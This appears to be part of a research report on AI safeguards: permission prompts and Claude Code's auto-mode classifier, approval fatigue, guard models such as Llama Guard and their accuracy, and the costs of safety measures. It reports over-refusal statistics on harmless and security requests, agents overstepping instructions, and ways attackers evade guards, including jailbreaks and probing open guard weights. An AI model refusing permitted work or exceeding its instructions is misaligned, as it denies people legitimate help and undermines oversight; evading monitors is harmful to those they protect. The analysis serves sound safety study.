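- **Agent permissions.** The company that makes an agent decides what it may do without asking. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every change to a file and every command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls a "safe default". The drawback was that nobody could give the agent a long task and walk away.

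Azure's filters have a high k because a developer has to apply to remove them. The Llama 2 prompt had a k close to zero because anyone could delete it, and the refusals it caused were obvious. Even a provider that favours caution may drop a default like that.

### What software security shows about safe defaults

Website owners faced a similar choice over encryption. HTTPS is a protocol that encrypts traffic between a site and its visitors so that outsiders can't read or alter it. To use it, an owner needs a digital certificate that proves control of the site's address. For years most certificates cost money, and owners had to install and renew them by hand. Many small sites didn't use HTTPS, partly because it mainly protected their visitors.

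The non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Its software checks that the applicant controls the site, and can install and renew the certificate automatically. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that the organisation had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. Some hosting companies went further and turned on encryption for all their customers. WordPress.com did this in 2016, so its site owners got HTTPS without doing anything.

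When Let's Encrypt launched, about 40% of the pages that users of the Firefox browser loaded were encrypted. By February 2020 the figure was 81%. Free certificates can't take credit for the whole rise, because other pressures were building at the same time:

- Google began favouring encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014.
- In June 2015 the US government ordered federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016.
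- Google's Chrome browser began labelling some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in January 2017, starting with those that asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

Firefox's figure passed 50% at about the time of Chrome's first warnings, so roughly 10 points of the rise came before the warnings and 30 after. Even the early growth can't be credited to free certificates alone, since the federal order and Google's search ranking were already in force. The warnings and the free certificates probably also strengthened each other, because the warnings gave site owners a reason to switch and the certificates left them little excuse not to. The federal order was closer to restriction than to attraction, although it applied only to government sites.

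The spread of HTTPS is encouraging for efforts to make the safest AI model the one developers prefer, because HTTPS mostly benefits people other than the site owner. But it was an easy case, since encryption costs very little to run and doesn't stop a site from doing anything its customers want, while a refusal or a filter sometimes does. Criminals also obtained certificates for fake banking sites, so HTTPS protected their victims' passwords from eavesdroppers but not from the criminals.

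Studies of cryptographic libraries, which are ready-made code for tasks such as encrypting a file, give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers could assign developers to different designs. With an older library, a developer may have to choose an encryption method and several settings, and some of the options are insecure. A simplified library has those choices built in.

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 256 Python developers attempted common programming tasks, each using one of five libraries. Libraries with simplified designs prevented some insecure choices by not offering bad settings. But developers still struggled to write secure code, or even working code, when documentation was poor or a feature such as secure key storage was missing.

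Good documentation and code examples helped developers produce working programs, even with the complicated libraries, but did not make the programs more secure. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, developers wrongly believed that it was also secure. A developer using a language model could make a similar mistake, because a chatbot that answers customers correctly looks finished even if nothing filters its output.

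The source of an example matters too. In an earlier experiment, *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar and colleagues asked 54 Android developers to write security-related code using different sources of help. Those who could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who had only the official documentation or books, but they were more likely to get their programs working than the official documentation group. Under a deadline, many developers would choose the example that works. Providers who want developers to use safe code therefore have to make it the easiest code to get running.

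### Approval fatigue

A default that asks a person to approve every risky action fails if the person stops paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to a single sentence in Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People often cite this figure for AI agents in general, but it applies only to Claude Code, and Anthropic did not explain which users or dates it covers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

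Users can accept most requests without being careless. If only one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still accept 99%. To measure attention, researchers need to know how often users reject the requests they should reject.

Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands in permission requests. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the study was about. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

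Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 89%. The published totals allow a fuller comparison:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. But the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that its new feature worked. The testers' lack of personal risk is a weaker explanation for the fall in rejections during a session, because it stayed the same throughout.

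Other researchers have found similar habits outside Anthropic's tests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code increased their approval rate by 9.1 percentage points over time. Among people who had reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But all three agents may also have improved over the same period.

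In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore be weak evidence of how much users trust an agent.

Warning developers about the dangers looks unlikely to make them read each request. In the survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who reported none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample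 was not representative, and people described their own behaviour.

Many users turn off permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Often the rule covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Few other figures directly measure how many users keep a default, and these show that a strict one can lose much of its effect even if the provider doesn't change it.

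One problem is that the requests contain little information for users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative requests to 31. In one case, an agent requested permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

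Users are more discerning when a request gives them something to judge. Anthropic found that they rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without looking closely. An agent that asked fewer but more informative questions might therefore get better answers. Permissions would still miss some problems. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents go beyond their assigned task without breaking any permission rule.

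Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. It also stopped charging these customers for the extra computing that the classifier needs. Under the rule above, developers have less reason to turn the safeguard off because it interrupts them less often and costs them less. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, adopted auto mode because constant requests had been pushing its engineers to bypass the checks.

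Evidence from real use is less clear than the experiment with testers. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, it can't show how often either mode leads to harm overall. People who chose auto mode may also have given their agents different work.

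The new default could make some developers less safe. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17% of them. That is a great improvement for someone who had switched off all the checks, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was arguably worse for someone who read every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

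## Safety tools released with models: Llama Guard and its successors

Guard models screen prompts and responses, much as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode screens an agent's actions. Since 2023, several providers have released guard models that anyone can download for free, so developers who use open-weight models no longer have to build a filter from scratch. Nobody appears to have counted how many applications use these models, and their measured accuracy varies greatly from test to test.

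### How Llama Guard works

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools and tests. The name reflects the project's aim of combining the work of attackers and defenders, whom security specialists call the red team and the blue team. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) presented the project as a way to "level the playing field" for developers.

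*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why existing tools for moderating online content suited chatbots badly. None distinguished between what a user asks and what an AI answers. Each enforced a fixed policy, and because the tools were available only as hosted services, developers couldn't retrain them for their own needs.

Llama Guard is itself a language model. Meta took the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and trained it further to do one job. For each check, the application sends it a block of text with four parts:

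1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the AI's.
2. A numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids.
3. The conversation.
4. Instructions on how to format the answer.

Llama Guard then writes "safe", or it writes "unsafe" and lists the codes of the violated categories on the next line. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI tells them to steal one from a zoo. Llama Guard classifies the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, and lists the code for criminal planning.

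Developers can use Llama Guard to check prompts, responses or both. Nvidia's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's documentation for the latest version, explains that checking the prompt stops a harmful request before the main model answers it, while checking the response lets the main model try to handle the request safely and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations but also led to more refusals.

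Developers can also adjust how cautious the guard is. Its first word is always "safe" or "unsafe", so the probability it gives to "unsafe" works as a score between 0 and 1. A developer worried about missing harmful requests might flag everything above 0.3, while one worried about blocking customers might set the limit at 0.9.

The training data was small. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, generated responses with a Llama model, and had Meta's red team label both. This gave them 13,997 labelled examples, and they used three quarters for training. The prompts included 3,915 about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

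Meta's researchers wanted Llama Guard to follow whatever list of categories it received rather than memorise Meta's. In some training examples, they therefore deleted the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe". As a result, a pharmacy can delete the category on controlled substances, and a developer with unusual rules can write new categories and add a few examples of each.

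### From the first version to Llama Guard 4

| Version | Released | Built from | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion parameters, six hazard categories |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 14 categories, eight languages, three sizes, one of which also reads images |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12 billion parameters, reads text and several images at once |

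Thirteen of the 14 categories come from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI. Meta added one for attempts to abuse tools that run code. The categories include violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction, but also defamation, copyright and specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Llama Guard could therefore catch unqualified legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot that might embarrass the company, as well as requests that endanger other people. A law firm would have to remove the specialised advice category for its own chatbot to be useful.

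Meta released two other tools with Llama Guard 4, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*. LlamaFirewall coordinates several guards. Prompt Guard 2 checks for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, the planted instructions that attackers use to hijack agents. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes it as a much smaller classifier, with 86 million or 22 million parameters, that labels text "benign" or "malicious". It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so developers must split longer documents. Developers may also need Prompt Guard 2 to protect Llama Guard, because Llama Guard is a language model that attackers may be able to manipulate.

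In August 2026, Meta's developer site still offered Llama Guard 4 alongside its newer Muse models, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it the company's latest safeguard model. Meta does not appear to have released a successor since April 2025.

Meta also does not seem to have released a guard with its latest open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced the model on 10 August, more than a year after Meta's previous open release, according to SiliconANGLE. The files Nvidia lists for the model include several versions of the weights, an image encoder and a component that speeds up responses, but no guard. Nvidia advises developers to "add appropriate guardrails" and leaves the choice to them.

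Meta had made it easier to use a guard with Llama 3.1. According to *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, Llama Guard 3 was on by default in Meta's reference code for Llama 3.1. The basic text example in Hugging Face's article on Muse Glimmer sends the user's prompt straight to the model and prints the response. Developers can still put Llama Guard 4 in front of Muse Glimmer, but they have to think of it themselves. Because developers often start from example code, this change could reduce the use of guards more than Llama Guard 4's age does.

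### Guards from other companies

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer writes a policy, which the model reads each time it classifies something. The model has no hazard list of its own. In *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, Groq, a company that hosts models, gives the example of a policy against prompt injection, with instructions, definitions and a required answer format. A travel agency could write a policy that allows its chatbot to quote the cancellation terms but forbids it to advise customers on their legal rights.

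The practical advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, a text-only model, is that its rules are easy to change. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, explains that companies used to train a classifier on examples of forbidden content, then collect new examples and retrain it whenever the rules changed. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they edit a document instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that developers can read the model's reasoning and choose how much it reasons before deciding.

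Llama Guard also accepts new categories, so the two differ less than they first appear. Inan and colleagues had some success giving it unfamiliar policies without further training. But *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of guards and other safety tests, lists every version of Llama Guard as not supporting custom categories. A developer with unusual rules would have to test whether Llama Guard follows them.

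| Company | Guard | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | 12 | Reads images as well as text |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 and 120 | Applies a policy written by the developer |
| Google | ShieldGemma | 2, 9 and 27 | Dates from 2024 and is built on Gemma 2 |
| IBM | Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 | Follows IBM's own catalogue of AI risks |
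| Nvidia | Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 8 | Accepts custom categories |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 and 8 | Has a third verdict, "controversial" |

Training sets have grown a great deal. *TRACE* reports 514,617 examples for Nvidia's guard and 1.19 million for Alibaba's. Alibaba's set is about 85 times as large as the one Meta collected for the first Llama Guard.

Providers may also release guards to compete for customers. Nolan reports that some observers saw gpt-oss-safeguard partly as an attempt to match Anthropic, whose reputation for stronger safeguards had helped it win business customers. Anthropic runs similar classifiers around its own models but does not offer them separately, so a company that wants them has to buy access to Claude. Companies can download OpenAI's guard and use it with a competitor's model, which can spread the safeguard further but gives developers less reason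 to choose OpenAI's main models.

### How many applications use a guard

Guard models are widely available. Microsoft's catalogue contains Llama Guard 3. It also contains OpenAI's guard, as Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* shows. Nvidia's catalogue has Llama Guard 4. Developers can also call Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare's servers instead of running it themselves, as described in Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*.

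Toolkits let a developer add a guard with a few lines of code and later replace it with another. One toolkit, from Mozilla.ai, a company founded by Mozilla, includes Llama Guard 3. Its *Llama Guard* page says the toolkit deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4 because that model needs image-processing software the toolkit doesn't install. The toolkit also returns Llama Guard's verdict without its score, so developers lose the simplest way to make the guard more or less cautious.

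Free tools can also lose their support. LLM Gateway, a company that resells access to hosted models, lists its only source of Llama Guard 4 as deactivated since 29 March 2026 on its page *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that the owners of LLM Guard, a popular open-source toolkit unrelated to Meta's model, stopped maintaining it on 9 July. The code still works but no longer gets fixes.

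François and colleagues found that developers of open safety tools often duplicate each other's work and produce incompatible tools. This makes safeguards more expensive to install, especially with open-weight models. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, tries to reduce duplication by maintaining free tools that companies can share. OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, and ROOST set up a community where developers compare their experiences with open safety models.

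None of this shows how many applications use a guard. Meta had counted more than 100 million downloads of Llama models when it launched Llama Guard, but nobody appears to have published a comparable total for guards. SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama* reports 3,641 stars for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars are bookmarks and don't measure use.

Even exact download counts would be a poor guide to deployment. Besides the problems with counting any model's downloads, some are particular to guards:

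- Researchers download guards to test them, and a guard that appears in many comparisons will collect downloads without protecting any application.
- Developers who call a guard through Cloudflare or Groq never download it.
- A developer may record the guard's verdicts without blocking anything.
- An application may check prompts but not responses, or only the first message in a conversation.

There seems to be no count of deployed guards and no study of what share of applications call one. The best estimate could come from a cloud company that hosts both Llama and Llama Guard, which could report how many of the accounts that use Llama in production also use Llama Guard. That number would be a minimum for how many of those accounts use a guard, because it would miss developers who run Llama Guard on their own machines or use another company's filter.

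In surveys, some developers say they want guards. In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues collected 110 responses from members of the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research organisations that support open AI. Respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10. Their main reasons were legal, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. They most wanted better safety tests, followed by automated attack testing and better guardrails. But respondents were probably more interested in safety than most developers, since they chose to answer a survey on it from an association that promotes open safety tools. Meta and IBM, which both make guards, led the Alliance's work on safety.

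### How accurate guards are

A guard can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Researchers therefore report both a detection rate, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags, and a false-flag rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells a guard, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They wrote or collected 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, leaving out borderline cases, and ran the test five times. A separate test of responses used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless prompt-response pairs.

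| Guard | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful responses detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% |

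Llama Guard 4 missed almost 30% of openly harmful prompts and flagged more harmless ones than any other guard in the table, so on this evidence a developer would have little reason to choose it. Qwen3Guard's lead depends partly on its strict setting, which counts a verdict of "controversial" as a flag. If those verdicts aren't counted, detection falls to 82.3%.

Part of Llama Guard's shortfall may come from disagreement about what is harmful. The sexual content category included a question about how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event, and another category included a plan to take credit for a colleague's work. Meta's hazard list doesn't clearly forbid either. When Llama Guard classifies such a prompt as safe, it may be applying its own policy correctly. Such disagreement can't explain all the misses, because most of the 11 categories, such as cyberattacks, self-harm and illegal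 activities, have a close equivalent on Meta's list.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used harder material. It tested every system on the same items, about 200 from each of seven existing safety tests, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 50.2% and flagged 3.8%. WildGuard, an open guard from outside the companies above, missed 10.9% but flagged 13.1%. WildGuard had an advantage because one of the seven tests came from the same project.

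Hu's results also show what Meta's extra training achieved. Llama 3.1, the general-purpose model Meta built Llama Guard 3 from, flagged 85% of harmless items when Hu asked it to moderate them. It missed only 8% of the harmful ones, but a filter that blocks nearly everything is useless in practice. Some of Llama Guard 3's misses again fall outside its policy, since one of the seven tests is about whether everyday actions are immoral, which Meta never trained it to judge.

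Size alone doesn't explain ShieldGemma's poor results. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares guards' average scores for classifying responses, with some of the scores taken from Alibaba's own report. The largest ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 65.6, while Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter guard scored 83.6. Nvidia's newer Nemotron-3.5-Safety, also with 4 billion parameters, scored 80.2, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 80.9. The people who compiled these figures make a competing guard, but they had no obvious reason to favour one rival over another.

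False-flag rates depend even more on the test. Granite Guardian flagged about one of the 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, but in *Semalith v1.4* (2026) it flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless items from the BeaverTails dataset. BeaverTails labels each prompt and response as a pair, so an alarming question with a harmless answer counts as harmless, and a guard may flag the pair because of the question. The rival classifier that *Semalith v1.4* introduces flagged 47.4% of the same items. Mozilla.ai found a smaller difference for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 2.8% of harmless prompts in one test designed to look suspicious and 12.6% in another.

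Meta's own test results also vary. Its documentation for Llama Guard 3 reports that the guard detected 93% of harmful English responses and flagged 4% of harmless ones. Meta later compared it with Llama Guard 4 on a different internal test, and the published figures imply that Llama Guard 3 had a detection rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 14%. Llama Guard 4 did slightly better, with 69% and 11%. The later test gave each hazard category equal weight, which probably made rare and difficult categories count for more. A developer who read only the first document would expect much better protection than the later test suggests.

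Performance also drops in languages other than English. On Meta's earlier test, Llama Guard 3 detected 93% of harmful responses in English and 81% across its other supported languages. On Meta's later test, Llama Guard 4 detected 69% in English but an average of 43% in seven other languages Meta trained it to handle (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). It also flagged fewer harmless responses in those languages, 3% compared with 11% in English, so it was less likely to flag responses in general.

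Independent evidence on other languages is thin. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested the largest ShieldGemma model on prompts in eight languages that asked for misinformation. It flagged 6% of them in English, 4% in Arabic and French, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. Llama Guard 3 did much better. But ShieldGemma flagged so few prompts even in English that its main problem was evidently with misinformation itself, and its results show little about the effect of language.

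Attackers also disguise their requests, which makes them harder to detect. Waibl and colleagues tested five specialised detectors on jailbreaks, and all of them flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests worded to look like jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detected 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests, evidently because it was reacting to the unusual form of the text. Most systems failed to recognise harmful requests written in ASCII art, where keyboard characters form the shapes of letters. General-purpose models did better than the specialised detectors on jailbreaks overall, but they were slower. Waibl and colleagues ran Llama Guard only on undisguised prompts and responses, so they did not measure how well it handles disguised ones.

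### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a guard's flags can be wrong even if its false-flag rate is low, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. In a hypothetical application that receives one million requests, 0.1% are harmful, and the guard catches 90% of them, or 900. If it also flags more than 900 of the 999,000 harmless requests, a false-flag rate of only about 0.09%, most of its flags are wrong.

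| | 4% of harmless requests flagged | 0.5% of harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 39,960 | 4,995 |
| All flags | 40,860 | 5,895 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | **2.2%** | **15.3%** |

In general, the share of correct flags is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-flag rate. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. Even if the first guard caught every harmful request, only 2.4% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless requests.

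The same guard does much better on a test in which half the items are harmful, as in Hu's. If it catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, about 96% of its flags are correct. It would also do better in an application that attracts a lot of abuse, where 54% of its flags would be correct if 5% of requests were harmful. Developers therefore need to estimate p, the share of requests that are harmful, for their own application before they can tell what a published score means for them.

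Qwen3Guard had one of the best results in *BELLS-O*, flagging none of the 300 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. If 0.1% of an application's requests are harmful, anywhere from about 7% to 100% of Qwen3Guard's flags could then be correct. A test would need around 3,000 harmless prompts, with none flagged, to show with reasonable confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

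How a developer should handle wrong flags depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reviews each one, they have to read about 45 flags for every harmful request that the first guard in the example catches. Reviewers would probably start dismissing flags without reading them, just as people often approve agents' actions without reading them. If the application blocks flagged requests automatically, it turns away 39,960 harmless ones, in addition to any that the main model refuses by mistake.

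One remedy is to send only the flagged requests to a second, slower guard, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If the second guard had the same error rates as the first but made independent errors, it would flag 810 harmful requests and 1,598 harmless ones. About a third of the remaining flags would be correct, but the system would miss 190 harmful requests instead of 100. The improvement would be smaller with real guards, which probably share many of their mistakes because a harmless question that mentions poison can trigger all of them.

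### False security

Some security researchers worry that open guards could make applications less safe. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila research institute, told Nolan that releasing gpt-oss-safeguard "can help attackers as well as defenders". An attacker who has the weights can try thousands of prompts in private until one gets past the guard, then use that prompt against every application that relies on the guard. The provider of a hosted filter sees every attempt. Attacks developed on open-weight models sometimes work on hosted models too.

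Robert Trager, who co-directs Oxford's AI governance initiative, replied that determined attackers will get through anyway. Without looking for one, his group had recently found a method that bypassed all the major providers' safeguards about 95% of the time. On this view, open guards are still useful against less determined people. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some harm at first but stronger defences in the long run, because researchers everywhere can study the guard and find ways to improve it.

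Trager's reply is convincing about casual misuse, which is also where attraction has the best chance of working. It doesn't address overconfidence among developers, who may install a guard and stop worrying. Meta tries to prevent this by warning on its *Llama Protections* page that no single guard prevents all risks and recommending that developers combine several. But developers often misjudge their own security, as the experiments with cryptographic libraries found. A developer who sees the guard block an obvious test prompt can't easily notice the 30% of harmful prompts that Llama Guard 4 missed in *BELLS-O*.

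Openness does make that weakness easier to discover. Waibl and colleagues could run many of the guards on their own machines, compare them on the same prompts and publish the results. A developer can then replace a weak guard or train it further on examples from their own application. But someone has to do this work, and a developer who installed Llama Guard 3 in 2024 still has the same guard unless they replaced it.

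Shared guards may also spread one company's idea of what is safe. Nolan quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who warned that if the industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it could cut short the search for what different sectors need. The concern applies less to gpt-oss-safeguard than to a guard with a fixed hazard list, because developers write the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard themselves. OpenAI's training still influences how the model interprets that policy, especially where the wording is vague. A hospital or school can inspect both the weights and the reasoning, so it can at least check whether the guard interprets its rules as intended.

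## What safeguards cost the developer

Safeguards can make a model refuse harmless requests, do worse at some tasks, respond more slowly or cost more to run. Each of these problems gives a developer a reason to choose another model or switch the safeguard off. The problems have eased for most developers since 2025 but remain serious in a few fields, above all computer security.

### Refusals of harmless requests

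Over-refusal happens when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. A guard model that mistakenly flags harmless content has the same effect on the customer.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built an early test, *XSTest* (2023), from 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones. It includes both because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts. The largest Llama 2 model refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it.

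*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, which language models produced by rewriting harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Evidently, much of the models' added caution came from providers making them quicker to refuse anything that sounded alarming. But every prompt in the test was meant to look suspicious, so a travel agency using these models would see far fewer refusals than the scores suggest.

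Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a new filter against dangerous requests refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

Safeguards can block legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security terms 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more common, perhaps because attackers often say the same thing.

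A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate in one field. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns network defence, and a model refuses 40% of those and nothing else. The provider sees an overall refusal rate of 0.04%, while a security team can't get help with two out of five of its network defence requests.

Better training can reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes rewarding a model for safe and useful answers instead of teaching it to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. A model trained this way can explain how a type of attack works but leave out the steps for carrying it out. OpenAI found that models trained this way were both safer and more helpful on requests that could serve good or bad ends. This helps a student more than an investigator, who may need the details the model leaves out.

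### Lower scores on other tasks

Safety training can also make a model worse at unrelated work, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax or safety tax. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects the accuracy of models that reason at length before they answer. They tested the models on mathematics and science questions before and after the training. Training on short, direct refusals lowered one 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by about 31%. Training on examples that reasoned about the request first lowered it by only about 7%, but the resulting model gave many more harmful answers than the one trained on direct refusals.

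*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) improved safety with a smaller loss of reasoning ability. Its 1,000 training examples showed a model reasoning through written safety rules before it responded. Safety scores improved by an average of 40% across four tests, while reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1% across five. The two studies used different models and tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, when safety training greatly weakens a model's reasoning, the loss is probably avoidable and due to a poor training method.

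Safety training sometimes improves a model's performance on other tasks. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers trained models on people's preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The small models got worse at standard language tests, but the larger ones got better at many of them. Providers can also mix ordinary material into the safety training to preserve the model's other skills, as Tsoy mentions. These results concern training a finished model, not removing dangerous material from the data beforehand.

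A safeguard may leave developers with less capability even if it doesn't weaken the model itself. When a request triggers a guardrail, Anthropic's Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Matt Suiche, a security specialist quoted in Powered by AI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, complained that just asking for secure code could cause this. If so, the safeguard gives worse help to developers who are trying to write safer software.

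### Delay and expense

Filters around a model need extra computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a pair of filters, one for prompts and one for responses, against 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, but running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The 2026 version reduced that increase to about 1%, partly by sending only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computing power. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models.

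With an open-weight model, the developer pays for the safety filter directly, but delay may be the bigger problem. Suppose a chatbot takes half a second to begin a response and six seconds to finish it. The customer will hardly notice a filter that takes 0.3 seconds to check the prompt. But if the developer also holds back the response until a filter has read all of it, which takes another half second, the customer waits about seven seconds before seeing any text. Checking the text in pieces as it appears shortens the wait, but the customer may see the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

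### A model of who pays for safety

A developer will accept some of these costs if accidents cost more. In Tsoy's analysis of how much safety a market would then supply, the provider and the competing firms make decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
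4. The firms decide how much to produce, and customers' demand sets the prices.

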